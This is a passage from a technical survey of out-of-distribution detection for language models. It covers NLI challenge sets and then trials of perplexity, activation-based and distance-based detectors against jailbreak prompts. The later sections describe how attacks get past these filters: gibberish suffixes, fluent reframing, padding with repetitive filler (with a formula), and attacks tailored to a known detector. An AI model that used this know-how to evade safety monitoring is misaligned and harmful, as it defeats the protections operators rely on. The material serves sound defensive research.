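A new domain harms performance in some cases but not in others. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, concludes that large language models tolerate mild background shifts because their training data are broad, but that performance can drop abruptly with a different language or highly specialised jargon. This favours detectors that react to large shifts and ignore small ones. Adding more domains to the training data is only a partial alternative to detection. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, pooling several datasets improved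 accuracy on unseen ones but left it far below the ID level.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) offers some evidence that the size of a shift can predict how much performance drops. The paper measures the similarity of two language models' writing by the error rate of a simple classifier trained to tell them apart. The more similar the writing, the better a detector of AI text trained on one model caught the output of the other, with a correlation of 0.755. Arora and colleagues' data show no such link. Their oracle detector, a simple classifier trained on word counts, had an AUROC of at least 96.7% on all twelve background shifts, but the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 22.6 points to a gain of 6.9. This may be because a language model's style is part of what identifies its writing as AI-generated, so a change of style alters the signal the detector relies on, whereas a sentiment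 classifier can often ignore a change from film reviews to restaurant reviews.

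## Stress tests that make language-model likelihood fail

A new domain changes many words in every text, which helps a detector that averages over tokens. Challenge sets, which researchers build to expose a particular weakness in a classifier, change less of the text or make it easier to predict. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues tested perplexity, MSP and their word-count oracle on eight challenge sets. One consists of altered IMDB film reviews. The other seven use MNLI as the ID data, and each MNLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it.

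| Challenge set | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, oracle | Arora and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 98.3% | 55.0% | 100.0% | Background |
| c-IMDB | 53.5% | 63.7% | 77.5% | Semantic |
| Negation | 44.5% | 60.5% | 99.9% | Background |
| Spelling Errors | 43.9% | 57.7% | 98.4% | Background |
| Word Overlap | 42.4% | 61.7% | 99.8% | Background |
| Numerical Reasoning | 27.5% | 75.8% | 99.7% | Semantic |
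| Length Mismatch | 19.6% | 51.6% | 100.0% | Background |
| Antonym | 4.5% | 55.3% | 97.3% | Semantic |

The oracle separates all seven sentence-pair sets from ordinary MNLI almost perfectly, so the differences show up clearly in word counts. Perplexity does worse than guessing on six of the eight sets. At the threshold that catches 95% of the challenge inputs, perplexity also flags at least 93% of the ID inputs on every set except HANS. MSP scores above 50% on every set but is never strong.

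### What each set changes

Six of the sets come from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). Word Overlap adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis, and Negation adds "and false is not true". Length Mismatch adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. These tautologies don't affect whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, so Arora and colleagues call all three sets background shifts.

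The term "background shift" fits Length Mismatch convincingly, but Negation less so. Contradictions in the usual training data often contain "not", so the word helps predict the label. By Arora and colleagues' definition, "not" is therefore a semantic feature, even though the link is an accident of how people wrote the examples. Word Overlap has the same problem, since hypotheses in MNLI that share words with their premise tend to follow from it.

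The Spelling Errors test misspells one word by swapping neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard. Arora and colleagues place the error in the premise, while *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) places it in the hypothesis. Either way, "background shift" is a reasonable label unless the misspelt word determines the answer.

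The Antonym set pairs each sentence with a near-copy that replaces one word with its opposite, so every pair is a contradiction. The Numerical Reasoning set draws on algebra problems. For example, a premise might give the fraction of his life that Adam spent in adolescence, and the hypothesis might say the fraction was smaller. Arora and colleagues label both sets semantic because they require particular kinds of reasoning. However, neither set contains an unseen class, and both also change the background. Antonym has an unusual amount of duplicated text, and Numerical Reasoning has a new subject.

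*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) provides some independent evidence on these labels by fine-tuning existing classifiers on a small number of examples from five of the stress tests. This removed the loss of accuracy on Word Overlap and Negation, as one would expect if the classifiers only had to learn to ignore a phrase. It also removed the loss on Numerical Reasoning but made the classifiers less accurate on the original data, which suggests that a different rule works on that set. Accuracy on Spelling Errors and Length Mismatch barely improved, so the method doesn't confirm every background label.

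For c-IMDB, crowdworkers reversed the verdicts of film reviews with as few changes as possible. In an example from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), "not all of the story makes full sense" became "some of the story makes sense". The workers revised about 1,700 reviews, according to *CORE* (2022). This is the least convincing semantic shift of the three, because the edited reviews have familiar labels and use ordinary words of praise and blame. The edits mainly change which plots and genres go with which verdict. Even an oracle trained on the edited reviews reached only 77.5%, so a detector without such training has little signal to use.

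### Confident errors on HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to test whether classifiers assume that a hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates, and the hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the templates. Arora and colleagues classify HANS as a background shift because of its repetitive syntax. That is fair, but HANS also removes the correlation between word overlap and label found in MNLI, where 2,158 training pairs support the shortcut and 261 contradict it.

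BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, predicted that the hypothesis followed for nearly every pair, so it was right on almost all of one half of HANS and wrong on most of the other. Flagging HANS inputs as out-of-distribution would be useful because close to half of the answers are wrong. Perplexity does this with an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 55.0% for MSP. Arora and colleagues explain that the classifier is overconfident because a feature it relies on is still prominent in the input but no longer indicates the right answer. On the domain pairs, MSP had responded best to the most harmful shifts. HANS is an exception, assuming that Arora and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier made errors like BERT's.

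Perplexity probably responds to the odd sentences in HANS rather than to the failure of the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues chose a small vocabulary in which almost any noun could go with any verb, so it is hard to predict whether a judge or a banker comes next. Some templates are also awkward, as in "The judge by the actor stopped the banker." The 261 MNLI pairs that contradict the shortcut are written in ordinary prose. There is no particular reason to expect perplexity to flag more pairs like them, although the classifier could make the same mistake.

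### Length

Total log-probability favours short texts, which is why short reviews ranked as more normal than those from IMDB. A token with probability $p$ has a surprisal of $-\ln p$ nats. Suppose, as an invented example, that a film review has 300 tokens at 3 nats each and a short restaurant review has 20 tokens at 5 nats each. The totals are 900 and 100 nats, so the restaurant review ranks as far more normal, although its words are more surprising. Dividing each total by the number of tokens and exponentiating gives perplexities of about 20 and 148, which correctly rank the film review as more normal.

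Per-token averages still depend on length. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) measured the average log-likelihood that GPT-2 gives to human-written passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews. It was −3.46 per token for 200-token passages (a perplexity of about 32) and −5.48 for 10-token passages (about 240). A likely reason is that the first few tokens have little context to predict them from. The averages for the shorter passages also vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.37 instead of 0.42.

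Janga and Zhan study detectors of AI-written text, which flag text with high likelihood. An OOD detector flags text with low likelihood, so the drift would make it wrongly flag more short passages. If the scores are normally distributed with those averages and spreads, a perplexity threshold that flags 5% of ordinary 200-token passages would flag about 83% of ordinary 10-token passages. HANS sentences are short, so perplexity may succeed on them partly because of their length.

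Even a score whose average stays fixed has a problem with short texts, because the spread alone changes the false alarm rate. For a threshold with false alarm rate $\alpha$ at length $n_0$, Janga and Zhan derive the rate at length $n$:

$$\alpha(n)=1-\Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share $\alpha$ above it. A rate of 1% at 200 tokens becomes 12.2% at 50. They tested this on Binoculars, a score that compares the perplexities of two models and has nearly the same average at every length. A threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts flagged 29.4% of them at 10 tokens.

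Their remedy is to set a separate threshold for each length. Over 300 random splits of the data, this kept the average false alarm rate between 4.93% and 5.02% for all three scores at all six lengths. It requires ID examples of every length, and detection is still weaker on short texts because they contain less evidence. Binoculars caught 59.1% of machine-written passages at 200 tokens but only 10.5% at 10. Using one threshold for different kinds of text can also hide differences in their false alarm rates. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood threshold flagged 13.2% of human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% from news.

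### Short added phrases

Arora and colleagues attribute the results on Negation and Word Overlap to the small size of the shift. A four- or five-word phrase leaves most of the sentence pair unchanged, so the two score distributions overlap heavily and the AUROC should be near 50%. Both measured values are below 50%, so the phrase must also be slightly easier to predict than the rest of the pair. For example, if a pair has 30 tokens that average 3.5 nats and the phrase adds four that average 2.5, the overall average falls to 3.38 nats and perplexity falls from 33 to 29. If the averages for ordinary pairs have a standard deviation of 0.7 nats, the AUROC is about 45%, close to the measured values.

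The oracle reaches 99.8% on Word Overlap because it learns to detect the word "true". Perplexity does not single out that word, so it adds the phrase's small effect to the ordinary variation of every other word. This is a smaller-scale version of the dilution in the 200-dimensional simulation.

The Spelling Errors result is harder to explain. A misspelling should make a word less probable, so perplexity should do slightly better than guessing, but its AUROC is only 43.9%. Arora and colleagues do not discuss this. The stress-test pairs may differ from the MNLI validation pairs in some other way. The oracle's 98.4% is some evidence for this, because random misspellings produce many different strings, and a classifier based on word counts would have trouble recognising misspellings it had not seen.

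Perplexity under newer models also rises only weakly for some changes that a reader would notice. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) had language models write full answers without commas or without the word "the", then measured perplexity under the corresponding base models. The perplexity of these answers was 1.15 times that of normal answers for Llama and 1.51 times for Mistral, and the paper describes the values as nearly identical to normal. If normal answers varied as much as Janga and Zhan's 200-token passages, those ratios would give AUROCs of about 59% and 76%. A detector with an AUROC of 59% would be of little use, and one with 76% would still produce many false alarms.

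Shifts that affect the whole text are easier to detect in longer texts. In Janga and Zhan's analysis, the length needed for reliable detection grows with the inverse square of the average change per token, so a shift half as large needs four times as much text. Extra length does not help when the shift is confined to a phrase of fixed length, because each added token reduces that phrase's share of the average.

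### Repetition

Repetitive texts produce the lowest AUROCs because repeated phrases are easy to predict. In an invented example, a premise and hypothesis total 30 tokens and average 3.5 nats per token, for a perplexity of 33. Adding 20 repeated tokens at 0.5 nats each lowers the average to 2.3 nats and the perplexity to 10. Length Mismatch has much the same effect, and the detector scores its text as unusually normal even though it looks strange to a reader.

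Almost half of each Antonym input is a copy of the other half, even though no phrase is appended. Suppose a 15-token premise averages 3.5 nats per token. In the hypothesis, the 14 copied tokens average 0.3 nats each, and the antonym has 8. The total is 64.7 nats over 30 tokens, which gives a perplexity of 8.6. The antonym decides the label and is by far the most surprising word, but the copied words keep the average low. Numerical Reasoning also has heavy overlap between premise and hypothesis, though less familiar content probably offsets some of the effect. Overlap alone doesn't guarantee a low perplexity, as HANS shows, because the first occurrence of a sentence can be surprising enough to keep the average high.

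In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated sentences up to 100 times and fed them to a language model with 750 million parameters. A single earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens, even when the sentence was made of random words. Further repetitions raised the probabilities until they levelled off. In the human-written training collection, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one immediately before.

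In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated "Answer is A" to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the probability of "A" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Its negative log-likelihood fell from 3.5 nats to nearly zero. Across models with up to 65 billion parameters, ten repetitions greatly raised the probability of whole sentences, including random ones. A single shared token was enough to start the effect, which was stronger in larger models.

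Yan and colleagues trace the effect to ordinary text. In Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again, so a model must learn this pattern to fit Wikipedia well. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports a strong correlation between repetition in the training data and loops in generated text. The detector therefore fails partly because the model extends a correct rule to text unlike anything people write, not simply because it was poorly trained.

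Recent work on text generation indicates that the mechanism persists. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as frequent in models of various sizes and architectures, including recent transformers, and more frequent in smaller ones. *DharmaOCR* (2026) still treats repetitive loops as a problem to reduce in models that transcribe documents. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two speech models that listen and talk at the same time by inserting the word "purple" into their conversations. The more often the word was inserted, the more often the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds.

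Generation and perplexity use the same token probabilities, so these results imply that repetition still lowers perplexity. None of these works reran the challenge sets, so they do not show whether a current model would reproduce the 4.5% result on Antonym. A stronger model might assign near-copies a lower probability because they are unusual hypotheses, or an even higher one because it is better at copying.

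Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to get past a perplexity detector. The amount required is small. If a text has $n$ tokens at an average of $m$ nats, filler at $r$ nats per token brings the average down to a target $t$ after

$$k=\frac{n(m-t)}{t-r}$$

tokens. Thirty tokens of gibberish at 8 nats need about 35 tokens of filler at 0.5 nats to fall below a threshold of 4 nats, a perplexity of 55. The attacker also needs the filler to leave the rest of the input effective, which the formula cannot show.

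### Predictable prose

A text can score as too normal without any repetition. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used three current AI systems to rewrite personal narratives and scored the results with GPT-2. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8. Rewriting lowered it to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, to 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and to 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.4's rewrites change almost only the style, and a detector that flags high perplexity would rank them as less anomalous than the originals. The paper reports that the two groups differ by 1.18 standard deviations. If both follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is about 20%, as low as on Length Mismatch. The rewrites resemble the simulated background values whose spread shrank. They are also more likely to occur in practice than a tautology repeated five times, since many people now edit their writing with language models.

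### Dilution

A short, very surprising passage can barely change the average surprisal per token of a long text. Suppose 20 tokens at 8 nats appear among 980 tokens at 2 nats. The average rises from 2 to 2.12 nats, and perplexity from 7.4 to 8.3. If the averages for ordinary texts of this kind have a standard deviation of 0.4 nats, the AUROC is about 58%, even though the 20 tokens alone have a perplexity of nearly 3,000. An anomaly in a long document or a long conversation with an AI agent can therefore go undetected even when no attacker is trying to hide it.

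Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a related result for transformers copying bit strings. If a model can copy some string confidently and correctly at any length, then for every sufficiently long version there is another string that it copies wrongly, and the two have almost the same average log-probability. They compared strings of zeros with strings of zeros ending in a single 1. As the strings grew longer, their average log-probabilities converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. The results were clear in a small model trained for the task and noisier in Gemma 3 4B, a general language model.

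Veličković and colleagues study perplexity as a way to choose between models, but the averaging works the same way in a detector. They note that LongPPL, an alternative that scores far fewer tokens, might not have this problem. Using it for OOD detection would require a rule for choosing the tokens before anyone knows where the anomaly is.

### Sliding windows

A detector can avoid choosing by scoring every short window of the text and keeping the highest score. If windows are 20 tokens long and start every 10 tokens, at least one contains 15 or more of the 20 surprising tokens in the example above. That window averages at least 6.5 nats per token, a perplexity of at least 665, compared with a perplexity of 7.4 for the surrounding text. Repetitive filler elsewhere in the text no longer helps an attacker, because low-scoring windows don't affect the maximum.

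More windows mean more chances of a false alarm. A text of 1,000 tokens has 50 separate windows of 20. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the windows are independent, about 39% of ordinary texts trigger at least one. To keep the rate at 1% per text, the rate per window must fall to 0.02%, which raises the threshold from 2.3 to about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. Each standard deviation is also larger, because short windows have noisier averages, as Janga and Zhan's figures for short passages show. A rare surname or a line of code could push a window in an ordinary document over the threshold, and this is more likely in longer documents.

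The best window size depends on the anomaly. Windows work well for a burst of strange tokens, but a modest change of topic or style affects every sentence a little and shows up better in the average over the whole text. A detector could use several window sizes, though this would add still more chances for a false alarm. No window size helps much with "and true is true", because the phrase is unsurprising even in a window of its own, or with Antonym, where the main anomaly is that the text is too predictable. Researchers have tested windowed filters on attack prompts.

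### Thresholds on both sides

Reversing the ranking would turn the AUROC of 4.5% on Antonym into 95.5%, so a detector designed to catch repetition could flag low perplexity. If the direction of the shift is unknown, a detector can flag both extremes, as the typicality test does, but this splits its false alarms between them. At a total false-alarm rate of 1%, each side gets 0.5%, and the upper threshold rises from 2.33 to 2.58 standard deviations above the average.

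The table estimates the effect on recall by converting the measured AUROCs into shifts, assuming that each pair of score distributions follows bell curves of equal width. The recall figures are therefore calculated rather than measured.

| Challenge set | Measured AUROC | Recall, high perplexity only | Recall, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 98.3% | 75% | 66% |
| Word Overlap | 42.4% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
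| Numerical Reasoning | 27.5% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Length Mismatch | 19.6% | 0% | 9% |
| Antonym | 4.5% | 0% | 43% |

The second threshold meaningfully improves detection only on Antonym, and it lowers recall on HANS by about nine percentage points. Detection rates for small shifts such as Word Overlap stay near the false alarm rate because their scores lie in the middle of the ID distribution, where neither threshold flags them.

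Innocent text can also have very low perplexity. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) examined highly predictable stretches of generated text and found that those with the most matches in the training data were typically standard wording such as legal disclaimers, licence terms and HTML tags. Applying the lower threshold to individual windows would flag much of this wording. An attacker who knows both thresholds can also add enough predictable filler to keep the average between them. By the formula above, adding 45 tokens of filler at 0.5 nats to the 30 tokens of gibberish lowers the average to 3.5 nats, which would be exactly normal in the earlier example.

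### Removing the reward for repetition

Another possible remedy is to compare two models. A fine-tuned model and its base model both predict a repeated phrase easily, so the phrase's log ratio should be close to zero. In the earlier example of a model fine-tuned on contracts, OOD text scored zero and contracts scored −1.5 per token. Repetitive filler would therefore not make an OOD text look like a contract, but many repeated clauses would make a real contract look more like OOD text. For example, a contract with 30 tokens at −1.5 and 20 repeated tokens at zero would average −0.9. These predictions follow from the arithmetic and need testing on real text.

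AI-text detectors that treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing tend to flag formal human prose. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reduced these false positives by comparing the score with that of a second model, GPT-2 fine-tuned on human text. The AUROC against the paper's New York Times texts rose from 83.8% to 99.2%, but the detector became worse at recognising output from unfamiliar AI systems.

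Training could also change how the model treats repetition. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificial texts that repeated one sentence many times, with a penalty that trained it to give each repetition a lower probability than the last. The model then produced far fewer loops when generating text, and its perplexity on ordinary text did not get worse. A detector built on such a model might rate Length Mismatch as unusual, although Xu and colleagues did not test detection. Antonym would be harder to detect because its hypothesis is a near-copy rather than an exact repetition, and a model must still assign fairly high probability to some copying because ordinary documents repeat names and set phrases.

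## Trials of detectors against attack prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its safety training would normally make it refuse. Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request as it is and change the wording around it or the form in which it appears. They keep the task signal and shift the background. (Attackers who can plant triggers in a model's training data have further options.)

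### Three ways to change the background

Some attackers use a program to search for a string of tokens that makes a refusal less likely when added to the request. The string usually reads as gibberish. Other attackers reframe the request in fluent prose, for instance by setting it in a story. Others translate it into a less common language or encode it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give one reason why changing a request's form can work as an attack. Pretraining covers many kinds of text, but safety training covers far fewer, so a model may understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it. The attack works because the background is out-of-distribution for the safety training, and this also gives an OOD detector a chance to catch it.

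Perplexity's behavior on ordinary text suggests that a perplexity filter would catch gibberish and miss fluent framing. Its response to another language should depend on how well the scoring model predicts text in that language. The filter would probably also raise false alarms, because many of these backgrounds also appear in harmless prompts. Novelists ask for help with violent scenes, and a harmless question in a rare language has about the same perplexity as a harmful one. Gibberish is less common in harmless prompts, although a line of code or a list of part numbers can have similarly high perplexity.

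### Perplexity filters against gibberish

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) ran an early trial of perplexity filters on five chat models with six or seven billion parameters. The attack appended 20 machine-optimised tokens to a harmful request. One filter scored the whole prompt, and another cut it into windows of 10 tokens and flagged the prompt if any window scored too high.

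The threshold was the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests with no attack text. For the windowed filter, it was the highest perplexity of any window in those prompts. Every AdvBench request therefore passed by design. The filter only had to detect added attack text, and the model's safety training still had to refuse the plain requests.

The last two columns show false alarms on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction-following.

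| Model | Attack success, no filter | Attacks passing the whole-prompt filter | Ordinary instructions flagged, whole prompt | Ordinary instructions flagged, windowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 0% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 70% | 0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 0% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4% | 1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 12% | 0% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | | | 6.3% | 8.9% |

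The windowed filter caught every attack. Detection was easy partly because the added text made up a large part of a short prompt. For example, if a 15-token request averages 3.5 nats per token and the attack adds 20 tokens that average 8, the overall average rises to about 6.1 nats, and perplexity rises from 33 to about 430.

The false alarm rates vary widely because the threshold was based on harmful requests, without regard to the perplexity of ordinary ones. Jain and colleagues concluded that blocking about one harmless prompt in ten would be untenable. They thought the filter could still be useful if an operator passed flagged prompts to another defence, such as a model that paraphrases them, or used the flags to look for malicious users.

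*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) describes a refinement by Alon and Kamfonas, who found that nearly 90% of strings from the same kind of attack had a perplexity above 1,000. To reduce the false alarms of a plain threshold, they trained a classifier on the prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. Length helps because short texts tend to have higher perplexity, as Janga and Zhan found. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledged that their method fails on attacks that people write by hand.

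### Attacks fitted to the filter

An attacker who knows about the filter can look for added text that is less surprising. Jain and colleagues simulated this by making the optimiser aim for low perplexity as well as a successful jailbreak. Almost all of the resulting prompts could get past the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% got past the windowed one. By that point, the attack worked about as well as sending the harmful request alone.

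In a further test, the most effective version of the fitted attack jailbroke the models 52% of the time on average and got past a windowed filter 32% of the time. If the two outcomes were independent, about 17% of attempts would have done both.

Jain and colleagues had expected worse results, because researchers had repeatedly broken similar detectors for images. An optimiser can change every pixel of an image slightly, but in text it has to swap whole tokens. As a result, attacking a language model takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacking an image classifier. The trial used the optimisers available in 2023, and Jain and colleagues warned that better ones could change the result.

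### Fluent attacks

An attacker can avoid surprising tokens altogether by reframing a request in ordinary prose. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources, including forums, chat servers and research papers, and added some of their own. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, among them Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. A guard model judged whether each answer complied with the harmful request, and three people checked a subset of its judgements.

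The perplexity detector used 10-token windows. Testing 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds produced 3,000 records. The detector flagged none of them, including the 346 that were successful jailbreaks.

The 3,000 records come from 100 prompts that appear 30 times each, so they are not independent tests. The thresholds are not independent either, since a prompt that stays below the lowest one also stays below the other four. If one reference model scored all the prompts, the result amounts to 0 detections in 100 attacks. A detector that caught 3% of such attacks would still miss all 100 about one time in twenty. The result is therefore less precise than 0 of 3,000 independent tests would be, but a detector that catches at most a few per cent of attacks is of little use.

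Most of the 346 successful jailbreaks also came from two models, with 260 from Granite 4.1 and 55 from Phi-4. With no defence, the other four models refused all 100 prompts. In this trial, choosing a model with better safety training would have prevented far more harm than adding the perplexity detector.

A separate rule based on a token ratio removed another 803 records (26.8%) whose perplexity had not crossed the threshold. Pratap and colleagues do not say how many of these would have been successful jailbreaks. Across the six models, 13.3% of attacks succeeded without a defence. Removing 26.8% of the records at random would have lowered that to about 9.8%, but the measured rate was 11.5%, so there is no sign that the rule was more likely to remove successful attacks than unsuccessful ones. The rule could also remove many harmless prompts, but the team did not test for this.

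Some of the differences are probably noise. Attackers' success rate against Gemma rose from 0% without a defence to 5% with the perplexity detector, and Pratap and colleagues count this as harm done by the defence. But a detector that only scores prompts and never flags any cannot change the model's answers, so random variation between runs is a likelier explanation.

The attackers in the trial did not adapt to the defences, so a determined attacker could do better. Pratap and colleagues also conclude that the attacks score at or below the harmless range, which would mean that no threshold could work. The trial supports this conclusion less firmly than it supports the finding of failure at the five thresholds tested, because it lacks false alarm rates on harmless prompts.

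Other defences did little better. Average attack success rates against four that alter, shorten or rewrite the prompt were between 10.7% and 16.0%. Two of these defences rely on the attack being in one removable or fragile part of the prompt, which is true of an added string but not of a story. The other two rewrite the prompt but keep its meaning, which preserves a fluent attack because the attack works through that meaning.

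Pratap and colleagues also tested attacks that spread a request over four messages, each harmless on its own. At the threshold they used, a monitor that scored the conversation after every message flagged 12.1% of the successful jailbreaks and 15.1% of the conversations in which no jailbreak occurred, which is slightly worse than flagging conversations at random.

### Separating a request's goal from its framing

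A fluent attack may use ordinary words even though its framing is unusual for the request it contains. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) treats each prompt as a combination of a goal (what the user wants) and a framing (how the prompt presents it). The framing corresponds to the background here. The idea comes from research on human decisions, where people respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality" although the facts are the same.

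In their account, a model weighs several considerations and complies if the total is high enough:

$$\omega(F)^{\top}(r-b) > U$$

Here $r$ contains the rewards of carrying out the request, $b$ contains the penalties, $\omega(F)$ contains the weights that the framing $F$ gives to each consideration, and $U$ is a threshold. Suppose a request scores +2 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, and the threshold is 0. With equal weights of 1, the total is −1 and the model refuses. If a framing doubles the weight on helpfulness, the same request totals +1 and the model complies. This is a simplified picture, and the detector does not depend on it being literally true.

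To separate the two parts, Farzam and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, and prompts that share a framing but differ in goal. The collection has 6,269 prompts. They then trained a small network that reads a language model's activations and produces two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{contrastive}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{orth}}L_{\mathrm{orth}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{recon}}L_{\mathrm{recon}}$$

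The contrastive part pulls together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal, and the framing vectors of prompts with the same framing. The second part penalizes overlap in direction between a prompt's goal and framing vectors. The third requires the two vectors together to contain enough information to reconstruct the original activations. The language model does not change.

Their detector, FrameShield, fits a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix to the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It finds the directions $u_i$ in which these vectors vary, with variances $\lambda_i$ from largest to smallest, and sets aside the first $r$ directions, which account for 80% of the variance. The score of a prompt with framing vector $v$ comes from the remaining directions:

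$$s(x)=\sum_{i>r}\frac{\left(u_i^{\top}(v-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The FrameShield score is Mahalanobis distance restricted to the directions in which harmless framings vary least. Suppose there are three directions, with variances 8, 1 and 1. The score leaves out the first, which accounts for 80% of the total variance. A prompt that lies 4, 2 and 1 units from the mean has a full Mahalanobis distance of 16/8 + 4 + 1 = 7 and a FrameShield score of 5. A prompt that lies 10 units away along the first direction only has a full distance of 12.5 but a FrameShield score of 0. Ignoring variation that is common among harmless prompts should reduce false alarms, but it also lets attackers vary their framing in the same ways without being detected.

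FrameShield flags a prompt if its score exceeds the 95th percentile for harmless prompts. The table gives the accuracy of the version that uses the best-separating layer. JBShield is an earlier detector that checks the activations for concepts such as toxicity. For the last column, Farzam and colleagues fitted the detector on some categories of goal, such as fraud, and tested it on others.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, familiar goals | FrameShield, new goals |
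|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 76% | 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 80% | 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 81% | 73% |
| Vicuna 13B | 63% | 81% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 59% | 74% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 94% | 65% |
| Qwen3 4B | 70% | 89% | 75% |

FrameShield beats JBShield on every model, but on five of the eight models it is less accurate on new goals than on familiar ones. These five include the two models with the best results on familiar goals. New goals should not affect a detector that responds only to framing, but the framing vector only partly separates framing from the goal. For Llama 3 8B, framing explains 22% of the vector's variance and the goal explains 18%.

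Some of this leakage may even help, because the collection includes harmless goals in the same sorts of fictional setting as the harmful ones, and a detector could not tell those apart by framing alone. Farzam and colleagues say they deliberately kept some overlap because a coherent prompt has a framing that suits its goal. The published experiments vary only the goals. A test with new framings would be more important for security, since these attackers change the framing.

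### Distance from harmless prompts and from attacks

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) applies Mahalanobis distance to models that accept both images and text. In a first test, a detector fitted to LLaVA's activations on 414 harmless examples separated harmless inputs from three collections of attacks with an AUROC of 99.4%. However, the harmless test inputs came from the same dataset as the training examples, so any difference between that dataset and the attack collections, even one unrelated to harm, would have helped the detector.

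JailDAM is a detector that learns to reconstruct harmless inputs and flags those it reconstructs badly. Adding harmless inputs from unfamiliar fields, such as questions about medical images, lowered its AUROC from 91.3% to 70.6%. Recall, the share of attacks it caught, fell only from 97.6% to 94.5%, but precision, the share of flags that were correct, fell from 94.9% to 56.9% because JailDAM also flagged many of the unfamiliar harmless inputs.

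The proposed remedy also measures distance from known attacks. It compresses the activations to 256 dimensions, then fits one Gaussian to each harmless dataset and one to each attack dataset. The score is the distance to the nearest harmless Gaussian minus the distance to the nearest attack Gaussian, so a high score indicates an attack. This approximates the likelihood ratio, which is the optimal test statistic under the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

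| Input | Distance to nearest harmless group | Distance to nearest attack group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmless prompt | 4 | 15 | −11 |
| Unfamiliar harmless prompt | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| Familiar kind of attack | 12 | 5 | +7 |
| New kind of attack | 12 | 14 | −2 |

Distance from harmless prompts alone cannot distinguish the prompts in the last three rows. The difference in distances lets the unfamiliar harmless prompt through and flags the familiar attack, but with a threshold of 0 it also lets the new attack through.

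In the main experiment, the researchers trained the detector on two kinds of attack from one large collection and tested it on a third. On a test set that included this unseen kind among other attacks, the detector reached an AUROC of 98.6% with LLaVA, catching 97.2% of attacks but also flagging 15.2% of harmless inputs. With Qwen2.5-VL, another model of this type, it flagged about 24% of harmless inputs. The researchers chose thresholds that balanced missed attacks against false alarms, and they note that an operator could choose a stricter one.

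The detector failed on attacks spread over several messages because they were too different from the training data. Five to ten examples of such attacks were enough to improve detection greatly. The method is therefore practical for an operator who can collect new attacks quickly, but it gives little protection against the first attacks of a new kind.

### Attackers who know the detector

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested detectors against an attacker with full access to both the model and the detector. One of their targets was HiddenDetect, which compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusals. They set its threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts and then tailored attacks to it. HiddenDetect caught almost none of them, and 78% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

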